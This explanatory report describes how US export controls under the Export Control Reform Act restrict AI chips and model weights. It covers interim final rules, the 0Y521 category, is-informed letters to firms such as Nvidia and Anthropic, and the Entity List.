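# Emergency export controls on AI chips and models under the Export Control Reform Act

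## What is an export control, and what powers does the 2018 Act give Commerce?

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country, or on sharing them with foreigners. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main statute for civilian items and for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Another law, the Arms Export Control Act, covers most weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2019), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, attributed decades of controversy over these laws to the difficulty of balancing national security against the competitiveness of American exporters.

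Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to keep the most powerful AI chips away from certain countries, especially China. In January 2025, it wrote a control on AI models but never enforced it. In June 2026, a letter from Commerce led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days.

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. Developers join many thousands of these chips into clusters. Model weights are the numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. BIS explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the weights are the valuable part of a model because the rest is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Someone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it.

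### How a license requirement works

Most controls under the EAR are license requirements, meaning the exporter may not send the item until BIS gives permission. Most American exports need no license, but working out whether a particular export does takes several steps.

An exporter first determines whether the EAR apply. BIS describes the items and activities within its jurisdiction as "subject to the EAR." If neither the item nor the exporter's activity is subject to the EAR, the exporter has no obligations under the regulations, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

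BIS classifies items using the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit of the number gives the category, and the letter gives the type of item. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. The entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. When BIS created 4E091 for model weights in 2025, it put them under computers (4) and classified them as technology (E) rather than software (D). An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is labeled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

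Whether an export needs a license depends on the item's ECCN, where it is going, who will use it and what for. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets requirements by both destination and end use. It is an interim final rule, meaning one that binds before the public has commented on it. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, because BIS judged the risk of diversion there to be unacceptable. An exporter also needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center, in any country, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China).

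A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license. BIS can also write an exemption into the license requirement itself, as it did in November 2026 for chips going to US-headquartered companies in the five named countries, subject to reporting duties.

Everyone else has to apply, and the outcome depends heavily on the license review policy that BIS has announced for that kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse, and the applicant has to give them a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, which BIS chose for the data-center control just described, they weigh the particulars without presuming either answer. In the 2025 rule on chips and weights, for instance, BIS planned to consider the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power or the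 performance of the model, and the security measures that the recipient had agreed to. A license requirement is therefore close to a ban under a presumption of denial, but may mean only a delay and some paperwork under case-by-case review.

The November 2026 rule refers to AI chips as "Super Intelligence (SI)" semiconductors. In Executive Order 14434, of September 29, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new official texts. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), notes that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and leaves earlier statutes and regulations unchanged. Agencies have mostly complied, though both terms still appear on their websites, as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

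### Export, reexport, in-country transfer and deemed export

Congress defined the acts that Commerce can license in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, in wording close to the definitions that BIS (2016) had written into the EAR two years before the Act.

An **export** is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, where "item" means a commodity, software or technology. Flying a crate of AI chips from San Francisco to Kuala Lumpur is an export, and so is copying a file of model weights from a server in Oregon to one in Frankfurt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export* (2016), an item that passes through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the final destination. An export does not require a sale. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section requires controls to apply regardless of the underlying transaction,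 and its examples include a "voluntary decision" as well as a purchase order. A developer that sends weights from the United States to its own London office has exported them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexport* section of the EAR defines a **reexport** as a shipment from one foreign country to another. If a Malaysian firm lawfully imports American chips and later ships them to China, the second shipment is a reexport. The firm may need a US license for it, because US jurisdiction continues to apply to an item after it leaves the United States.

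An **in-country transfer** occurs when an item gets a new user or a new use without leaving the foreign country it is in, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) section. The Malaysian firm makes one when it sells its chips to another buyer in Malaysia. In November 2026, BIS relied on this idea to cover data centers abroad that received their chips lawfully and only afterwards began supplying large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. The operator, or whoever makes the transfer, now needs a license even though the chips have not moved. Data centers that were already selling such access got 90 days to obtain one.

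The definition includes the word "foreign", so a Texas company's sale of a rack of chips to another Texas company for use in Texas is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

A **deemed export** is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. For someone with more than one nationality, BIS uses the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. What counts as a "release" is contested. Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco gives a file of unpublished weights to a visiting researcher who is an Indian citizen without a green card. If the weights count as technology, the laboratory has made a deemed export to India. Whether it needs a license depends on how BIS controls that technology for India.

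BIS limited this definition to technology and source code "but not object code", which is software in the form a machine executes. BIS classified model weights as technology in 2025, so the definition covers them, but it would not if they were treated as object code. The definition's term "foreign person" excludes U.S. citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals such as refugees. Among companies, it covers only those not incorporated or organized to do business in the United States, so under this wording an American-incorporated subsidiary of a Beijing company is not a foreign person.

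### A permanent statute that needs no emergency

For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, U.S. export controls operated without an export control statute in force. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed for the last time in August 2001, and Congress did not renew it. Presidents kept the regulations going under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate foreign commerce after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. They extended the declaration each year to keep the ordinary licensing system running.

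Congress ended this arrangement on August 13, 2018, by keeping the existing rules in place under a permanent statute. The 2018 Act repealed most of the 1979 Act "as continued in effect pursuant to" IEEPA, and it defined the EAR to include the regulations in force under IEEPA on that date.

ECRA does not require the President to declare an emergency, or any official to find that one exists, before controls are imposed. Under the Act, the President "shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers to carry out a list of policies. The word "emergency" in "emergency export controls" therefore describes speed and circumstances rather than a legal trigger. BIS acts in days or hours because officials think waiting would be dangerous. It can act that quickly chiefly because of a legal exemption from the usual duty to give the public notice and take comments before a rule becomes binding.

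Congress said that export controls are to be used only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only to the extent necessary for two aims. The first is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US national security. The second is to further US foreign policy significantly or fulfill international obligations. This broad standard applies whether or not there is a crisis.

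### What the President and the Secretary may do

ECRA gives the President two kinds of control. The first covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, whether an American or a foreigner moves them. The second covers activities of "United States persons, wherever located" that relate to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Congress added "security" in December 2022. The list does not include AI. An American engineer abroad who works for a foreign intelligence service can fall under the second control even if no American item is transferred.

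In practice the Secretary of Commerce exercises most of this authority, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. In the next section of the U.S. Code, Congress set out sixteen tasks and powers, and these are the ones that bear on a fast control over chips or models:

- The Secretary maintains the list of controlled items, and a separate list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy.
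- The Secretary requires licenses, attaches conditions to them, and can suspend or revoke them later.
- The Secretary creates exceptions to licensing requirements.
- The Secretary informs people that they need a license, either by changing a regulation or "individually by specific notice". BIS uses such notices, which lawyers call is-informed letters, to bind a single company.
- The Secretary can demand information from American and foreign persons, and can inspect, detain or seize controlled items that seem about to leave unlawfully.
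- The Secretary can take any other action that is necessary to carry out the statute and that no other law prohibits.

The last item is worded broadly, but it covers only actions that carry out the rest of the statute, so a lawyer relying on it must point to another provision that the action serves. Congress also borrowed a limit from IEEPA, so Commerce may not use ECRA to block items that IEEPA exempts, including informational materials. Congress also directed the Secretary to set up a process for assessing whether foreign suppliers offer a comparable item in such quantity that an American control would be ineffective, and for addressing the disparity where they do.

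The rules are stricter for weapons of mass destruction. Americans need a license to support work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons, even when Commerce does not ordinarily control the items involved. The Secretary must deny the license if the activity would make a material contribution to such a weapon. No comparable rule exists for AI models as such, so the executive branch can choose whether to approve or deny a license.

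### Penalties

People and companies other than the exporter can also be liable. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section makes it unlawful to cause, aid, permit or attempt a violation. It also prohibits buying, storing, using, selling or financing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A data center that knowingly runs smuggled chips therefore violates the law even if it had no part in the smuggling.

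The maximum criminal penalty for a willful violation is a $1,000,000 fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. A conviction can also bring forfeiture of the goods and the proceeds. Civil penalties do not require willfulness, but Commerce must first give notice and the opportunity for a hearing on the record. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress originally set the fixed sum at $300,000, and it has since been adjusted for inflation (Code of Federal Regulations, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept statisticians from producing the price data for October 2025. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the old amounts.

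An unlicensed chip shipment worth $40 million exposes the seller to a fine of up to $80 million, because the maximum is twice the transaction's value when that exceeds the fixed sum. A file of model weights that passes between two offices of the same company has no obvious transaction value, so the maximum may be only the fixed sum, which is trivial for a leading AI developer. As further civil sanctions, Commerce can revoke a company's licenses and forbid it to export any controlled item. After a criminal conviction, it can bar the offender from exporting anything, controlled or not, for up to ten years.

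## How can Commerce make a rule binding without advance notice?

Penalties for violating an export control apply from the day it takes effect, which can be the day the public first sees it. Most federal agencies cannot act that fast because the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make rules, normally requires them to publish a proposal, take comments, and then wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect.

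### The exemption in section 4821

Commerce can make an export control rule binding without advance notice because Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts "functions exercised" under ECRA's export control provisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with exceptions for civil penalty cases. The word "functions" also covers license decisions and letters to a single company.

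BIS can skip the proposal and the waiting period, but it must still publish any rule meant to bind everyone. The Act's exemptions do not cover section 552 of Title 5, which requires agencies to publish their general rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

ECRA's exemption made it much easier for BIS to issue rules without advance notice. When BIS issued *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* in April 2018, four months before the Act, it was working under emergency powers. It had to argue that the rule involved a military or foreign affairs function, which the APA excuses from notice and comment. It also had to find good cause for skipping the 30-day wait, and its reason was that delay would give dangerous buyers more opportunity to obtain the items. By January 2020, BIS needed only a sentence citing the exemption.

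The lapsed 1979 Act contained a similar exemption. An older edition of the U.S. Code shows that Congress followed it with a paragraph on its intent for public participation, but Section 4821 has no such paragraph.

The President must still tell the Senate banking committee and the House foreign affairs committee in advance about any proposed amendment to the EAR and explain its purpose. The section sets no minimum period for this notice and gives the committees no veto.

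### From draft to binding rule

BIS usually drafts its rules out of public view. *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the new controls explained why BIS's rule-writers had been so hard to reach for the previous two weeks.

BIS then consults other departments, as ECRA requires, and its own procedures call for Defense and State to concur in some controls. Section 4821 lifts the APA's requirements but leaves the President's own instructions in place. Under Executive Orders 12866 and 13563, agencies still weigh a rule's costs and benefits, and the White House budget office then reviews the rules it considers significant.

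BIS sends the finished text to the Office of the Federal Register, which makes it available for public inspection, often a few days before publishing it. Filing for inspection normally counts as legal notice to the public, so a rule can bind before it is published. The chip controls in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on December 2, 2024, three days before publication.

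BIS also chooses the effective date, which is not always early. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was an interim final rule too, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The delay gave a new administration time to change course, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

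BIS can add a savings clause that lets shipments already on their way when a rule takes effect finish the trip under the old rules within a set time.

BIS can invite comments after a rule takes effect, but it doesn't have to. It issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) directly as a final rule, without inviting comments. If comments persuade BIS to change a rule, it issues another one, which can also take effect immediately. It can suspend a rule just as easily. According to the Federal Register (2025), BIS published an interim final rule on September 30, 2025, and stayed it for one year starting November 10, about six weeks later.

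### October 7, 2022: the first AI chip rule

On October 7, 2022, BIS released the rule that began the current controls on AI chips for China. Its docket number, given in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), is 220930-0204. BIS docket numbers appear to start with a date. For example, a rule signed on December 17, 2019 has the number 191217-0116. The text of the 2022 rule was therefore probably close to finished by September 30, a week before its public release.

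The rule took effect in three stages, which Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out for the law firm's clients:

- **October 7:** restrictions on equipment and other items for making semiconductors, six days before the Federal Register printed the rule.
- **October 12:** restrictions on Americans who support advanced chip production at certain plants in China.
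- **October 21:** controls on advanced computing chips and supercomputers.

So exporters of AI chips had two weeks' warning, while exporters of chip-making equipment had none.

To reduce short-term damage to supply chains, BIS also issued a temporary general license, a permission open to anyone who met its terms. It ran from October 21, 2022 to April 7, 2023, according to JD Supra (2022), and allowed limited manufacturing in China of items meant for use elsewhere.

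Officials explained the rule at a public briefing on October 13, the day it appeared in print. Comments were due on December 12, but BIS later extended the deadline to January 31, 2023, saying that commenters needed more time and could benefit from its continuing outreach.

BIS responded in October 2023 with two more interim final rules. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered chips and supercomputers, and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) addressed comments on chip-making equipment. Both took effect on November 17, 2023, and BIS accepted further comments until December 18.

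The comments did not lead to a general loosening of the controls. BIS exempted some chips for consumer uses, but it redrew the performance limits and extended the licensing requirement worldwide for companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the package. BIS published further corrections and clarifications in April 2024.

The gap between the first rule and its revision gives a rough estimate of how much delay the exemption avoided. If BIS had proposed the rule in October 2022 and imposed it only after answering comments, the same pace would have delayed the controls until November 2023, giving Chinese buyers 13 months to stock up.

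### November 2026: four days from announcement to effect

BIS's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated Sunday, November 15. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on Monday, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on Thursday, November 19. Most of it became binding that day, but data centers abroad already selling computing power to Chinese companies got extra time.

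The press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. Neither is among the departments that Commerce must consult under ECRA. Commerce issues the rule under its own legal authority, but others in the government can evidently draft it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a 30-day savings clause for shipments already on their way that meet its conditions. Data centers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Comments close on January 19, 29 days before that deadline. In 2023 BIS took almost nine months from the close of comments to publish its revisions, so a data center operator would be unwise to wait for a comment to change the rule.

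The Bureau of Industry and Security also created a faster way to add countries later. The license requirement applies to the five named countries and to any other country that the Secretary of Commerce designates after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

### The 0Y521 holding category

A sensitive new technology that matches no entry on the Commerce Control List falls into EAR99, the lightly controlled default category, and writing a good permanent entry takes time. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created a temporary classification for such items, 0Y521. The "Y" is a placeholder for the letter that identifies the type of item, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521.

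To use the category, Commerce needs the agreement of Defense and State. It must also determine that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. Once BIS publishes a description of the item, exporters need a license to send it to any country except Canada, and officials review applications case by case. BIS excluded these classifications from its ordinary appeals process.

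The classification lasts one year. BIS can renew it for a second and a third year if the United States has asked the relevant international group to adopt the same control. After the third year, BIS can extend it only if the Under Secretary who heads BIS determines that an extension is in the national interest. If BIS neither renews the classification nor moves the item to another entry, the item becomes EAR99.

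BIS still publishes a 0Y521 control in the Federal Register, like any other rule. The process is quicker because BIS can work out the permanent control list entry and negotiate with allies after the control is in force.

#### Software for analyzing satellite imagery

BIS used the category for an AI product in January 2020. The rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (Federal Register, 2020), was signed on December 17, 2019, and took effect when it was published on January 6. BIS accepted comments until March 6, explaining that it wanted the control in place immediately but also wanted to hear from the public.

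The control covered software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used on images, to analyze satellite pictures and similar data. The software also had to do four things:

- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples
- standardize the scale, color and rotation of the positive examples
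- train the network to detect the chosen object
- use the trained network to find that object by matching its rotational pattern.

A program that lacked any one of these features was outside the control. Such a narrow description leaves most of the industry unaffected, but developers can easily design around it.

The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on dual-use items and conventional arms. Because of the pandemic, the group did not formally meet in 2020 and held only limited discussions in 2021, as BIS explained in its second renewal notice. BIS first renewed the control in January 2021, and the second renewal extended it to January 6, 2023.

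In June 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed January 6, 2023 as the date the software would become EAR99, with no later extension. The control has lapsed unless BIS has moved the software to another entry, even though the description remains in the regulations.

The category worked as planned for the tritium targets in the April 2018 rule. BIS listed them in August 2016, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to control them in June 2017, and BIS gave them a permanent entry the following April, 20 months after first listing them.

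The law firm Mayer Brown suggested the same category for AI models in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Once officials have identified the technical features that concern them, BIS could publish a 0Y521 entry, and all developers would know which models are controlled.

### Emerging technologies under section 4817

Congress wrote a separate procedure for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not cover. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code divides this procedure into identifying a technology, controlling it and seeking agreement abroad.

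Subsection (a) requires the President to run a continuing interagency process to identify the technologies, using both public and classified information. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how export controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period."

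Subsection (b)(1) then directs the Secretary of Commerce to control the technologies identified. The Secretary can publish regulations or impose "interim controls", for example by informing a person that an export needs a license. Under (b)(2), the Secretary may set the level of control in coordination with Defense, State and other departments, taking account of likely users and uses. At a minimum, with limited exceptions, a license is required for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China.

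The Secretary of State must also propose the control to the relevant international group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the control unilaterally.

It is unclear how quickly Commerce can impose an interim control. Section 4817(b)(1) applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and identification includes public comment. On a literal reading, Commerce can impose the control without writing a regulation, but only after it has identified the technology. The government could answer that Congress never specified when the comment period must take place, and that an interim control would be of little use if it had to wait for a full consultation. Section 4821 does not resolve this, because it lifts only the APA's comment requirement and section 4817 has its own.

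Early practice leaned toward consultation. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) expected a "regular order" interagency process, and in November 2018 Commerce asked the public how it should identify emerging technologies, listing 14 categories of interest, as Ambrose (2018) reported. BIS invited comments on the specific imagery software it controlled only once that control was in force, though it later called the control consistent with section 4817. Commerce moved further from consultation in June 2026, when it cited (b)(1) in its letter to Anthropic.

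### What slows a rule in practice

The table compares the main procedures. The times exclude drafting and negotiation inside the government, which usually take much longer.

| Form | When it binds | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary APA rule | After a proposal, a comment period and a 30-day wait | Whatever the agency's statute allows | Until the agency changes it |
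| Interim final rule | On release for part of the October 2022 rule; three days after filing in November 2026 | Any items, destinations and uses within ECRA; all exporters | Until BIS changes it |
| 0Y521 entry | On publication; 20 days after signature in January 2020 | A described item, to every country except Canada | One year, with two one-year renewals; longer only if the Under Secretary so determines |
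| Regulation under section 4817 | After interagency identification, with a comment period | Identified technology, to embargoed countries at least | No fixed end; possible review after three years |
| Interim control by notice under section 4817 | When the person receives the notice, if identification is complete | Identified technology; the person notified | No fixed end |

Political indecision can last longer than any of these periods. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster wrote that companies could not be sure during those 18 months which parts still applied, because some had restated older BIS guidance. The November rule also addressed remote access to chips, and Wiley Rein called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*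 (2026).

Drafting is the other main source of delay. A general rule has to define its subject precisely enough for thousands of exporters to apply it without asking BIS. For chips, that means performance limits, which BIS had to redraw about a year after first setting them. For an AI model, officials would have to decide which measurable features make it dangerous, then define them narrowly enough to exclude harmless models. If officials are worried about one product from one company, they can avoid most of that work by naming the product in a letter.

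## How can Commerce restrict one exporter or one foreign buyer overnight?

BIS can send one company an is-informed letter that requires it to get a license, even for a product its competitors may ship freely. If officials are worried about a foreign buyer, they can add it to the Entity List, a published list of foreign parties to whom nobody may send specified items without a license. BIS can also issue a temporary denial order against someone who seems about to break the export rules.

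### Is-informed letters

BIS has written the power to send these letters into at least ten paragraphs of Part 744 of the EAR, which deals with dangerous end uses and end users. A letter takes effect immediately and avoids the delay of rulemaking, as Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). BIS still has to connect it to one of the risks that Part 744 describes. Four of its sections matter most for AI:

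- BIS's *§ 744.23 “Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use* covers the risk that an item will end up in a supercomputer or an advanced chip plant in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers diversion to the armed forces of China, Russia and five other countries, or to companies that support them.
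- Intelligence branches of foreign armed forces fall under BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. Commerce cited this section in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*
- BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* covers front companies for parties on the Entity List. It also covers foreign parties that BIS could put on the list but has not.

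A BIS letter can restrict more than the standing rules in the same sections do. For China, the military-use section ordinarily covers only certain items, and only when the exporter knows about the military use. By letter, BIS can require a license for any item if it finds an unacceptable risk of diversion, even if the exporter believes its customer is a civilian business. Exporters that have received no letter must still obey the standing rules.

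#### What a letter contains and who can send it

The regulations set few requirements for the notice's contents. When BIS uses section 744.11 against a foreign party that it considers a threat, the notice must state the license requirement, any limits on license exceptions, and the policy for reviewing applications. The other three sections require only that BIS inform the company that it needs a license for specific exports. None of the four requires BIS to disclose its evidence or set an end date.

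The choice of section affects how hard it is to get a license. BIS presumes denial under both the military-use and the military-intelligence sections. Under the February 2025 version of the supercomputer section, BIS also presumed denial for most Chinese buyers but reviewed applications for some less powerful chips case by case.

The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, an official several ranks below the Secretary, must give or direct any notice under the supercomputer and military-use sections. Section 744.11 assigns this role to two other officials of similar rank, and the military-intelligence section does not specify an official. None of these sections requires BIS to consult another department before sending a letter, although the interagency committee that runs the Entity List can also decide to notify a company privately.

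BIS may give notice orally under three of the four sections if it follows up in writing within two working days. The military-intelligence section has no such provision. A phone call on a Friday evening can therefore bind a company all weekend, and the letter isn't due until Tuesday.

New rules often include a savings clause that protects goods already in transit. But when BIS imposes a license requirement by letter, an exporter that learns of it while a shipment is in transit may not proceed without a license. A June 2026 copy of BIS's instruction on these shipments lists nine of the paragraphs that allow letters but omits the supercomputer section. A company with chips at sea might therefore argue that it could finish a delivery after a letter under that section, but it would risk the penalties for an unlicensed export.

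#### Why letters are usually secret

A letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS does not need to publish it in the Federal Register. BIS also keeps license application information confidential unless the Secretary or the Under Secretary approves its release. Secrecy can help an investigation because a published warning would prompt a suspect buyer to look for another supplier.

Companies often disclose the letters they receive. Nvidia reported its 2022 and 2025 notices in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, because listed companies must tell investors about events that could seriously affect their business. Private companies have no such duty, and neither do listed companies whose lost sales are small, so nobody outside the government can say how many letters are in force.

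Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) that BIS was sending is-informed letters more often. Some recipients thought the practice unfair, she said, because BIS did not always send similar letters to their competitors. Leaving out competitors can also make a letter less effective, because the buyer can turn to one of them instead.

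BIS also sends milder notices. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes guidance for recipients of four kinds of notice, including "red flag" and "supplier list" letters, which alert a company to a foreign party that may be diverting goods. A company that receives either letter must look into the warning signs before shipping, but only an is-informed letter creates a license requirement by itself.

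### The chip letters of 2022 and 2025

On Friday, August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip, its forthcoming H100, or systems built around either chip to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this the following Wednesday in a filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). Nvidia told investors that the government's stated concern was military use. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, faced a similar restriction on its MI250 chip.

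Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, McGregor reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022). The letter also disrupted Nvidia's development of the H100, part of which was taking place in China. The government soon relaxed that part of the restriction and gave Nvidia a year to finish the work, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Officials who write a restriction in private get no public comments about such side effects, and they may have to fix them afterwards through licenses.

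The letters stopped the two most important sellers while officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finished the general rule. BIS announced the rule's chip controls six weeks after the letters, and they took effect for every exporter two weeks later, on October 21. In the same rule, BIS used the power behind is-informed letters to inform the public, through the Federal Register, that Americans needed a license to support the production of certain advanced chips in China.

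#### The H20 letter

Nvidia designed its H20 chip primarily for the Chinese market. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that exporting the H20 to China now required a license. Nellis and Freifeld reported on April 15 in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restrictions were indefinite and also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. Nvidia's shares fell 6 percent.

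NVIDIA (2025) reported an eventual charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and for supplies it had promised to buy. Few customers outside China wanted a chip made for that market, so much of the stock lost its value. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter before the letter arrived, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth in the remaining 18 days. It expected to lose about $8.0 billion more in sales the following quarter. By its estimates, the letter reduced sales by about $10.5 billion in less than four months.

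The letter also raised a legal question that Nvidia did not take to court. The government was reportedly concerned that the chips could be used in supercomputers, which suggests that BIS relied on section 744.23. That section allows notices about exports to "a certain end-user," but the H20 requirement covered all of China. BIS could answer that it sees the same risk with every Chinese buyer. If that answer is valid, the words "a certain end-user" hardly limit what BIS can do by letter.

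In late July, the government changed course and began reviewing applications for H20 sales, though it kept the license requirement. Some Chinese customers received licenses over the next few weeks. NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) shows that the company had shipped nothing under those licenses by August 27.

In August, the Trump administration announced a plan to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation to put the plan into effect (Fortune, 2025). ECRA forbids any fee for considering a license application, so such a regulation would have invited a lawsuit. The episode shows how much bargaining power a license requirement gives officials. Because Nvidia could not ship without permission, the government could discuss terms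 that no export rule contained.

#### The letters to chip-design software makers

In May 2025, BIS sent letters to the leading suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design and test chips before manufacturing. The letters required the companies to get licenses to supply the software to customers in China. Cadence received its letter on May 23 and Synopsys on May 29. Siemens, a German company with a large EDA business in the United States, also received one. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts while it worked out the cost.

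BIS rescinded the restrictions on July 2, while the United States and China were carrying out a trade truce. The restrictions had lasted about six weeks for Cadence and five for Synopsys. Because BIS had never issued a rule, it had none to repeal and no policy change to explain in the Federal Register.

### The Entity List

A letter can leave a dangerous buyer free to approach other suppliers. BIS can prevent this by publicly naming the buyer on its *Entity List*, which includes foreign companies, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. BIS can also list an address without naming anyone there, for instance when several listed parties share it.

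The restriction applies to every exporter, including foreign companies that reexport items subject to the EAR. Each entry specifies which items need a license and how BIS will review applications. An entry can cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary office computers. A license is required whether the listed party is the final customer, the purchaser, or an intermediary who handles the goods. BIS allows almost no license exceptions.

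#### Getting on the list

To add a party to the Entity List, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Courts use similar words for the suspicion police need to stop someone briefly, which is far less than proof. BIS does not have to show that the party broke any law. It can also list a company because the company's government persistently prevents American officials from checking where goods went.

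Section 744.11's examples of conduct that can put a party on the Entity List include support for terrorism, some weapons work and obstruction of end-use checks. AI development is not among them, but BIS describes the examples as illustrative. A rule issued in August 2008 expanded the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to request removal (BIS, 2008).

The End-User Review Committee decides which parties to list. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out how they vote. Any member agency can propose a listing, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a party. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency bodies in turn, then to the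 President.

Thirty days is a maximum, so members who already agree can vote the same day. Their decision also counts as every agency's clearance to publish, so BIS can skip the usual interagency review of a draft rule. BIS then amends the list through the Federal Register, without advance notice or comment.

#### Getting off it

Removing a party from the list requires a unanimous committee vote, so one department can block removal unless another takes the dispute higher. The listed party must apply in writing, and BIS estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours. BIS may remove a party that has stopped the conduct that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it. The committee's decision is final within the agency and cannot be appealed through the ordinary BIS process.

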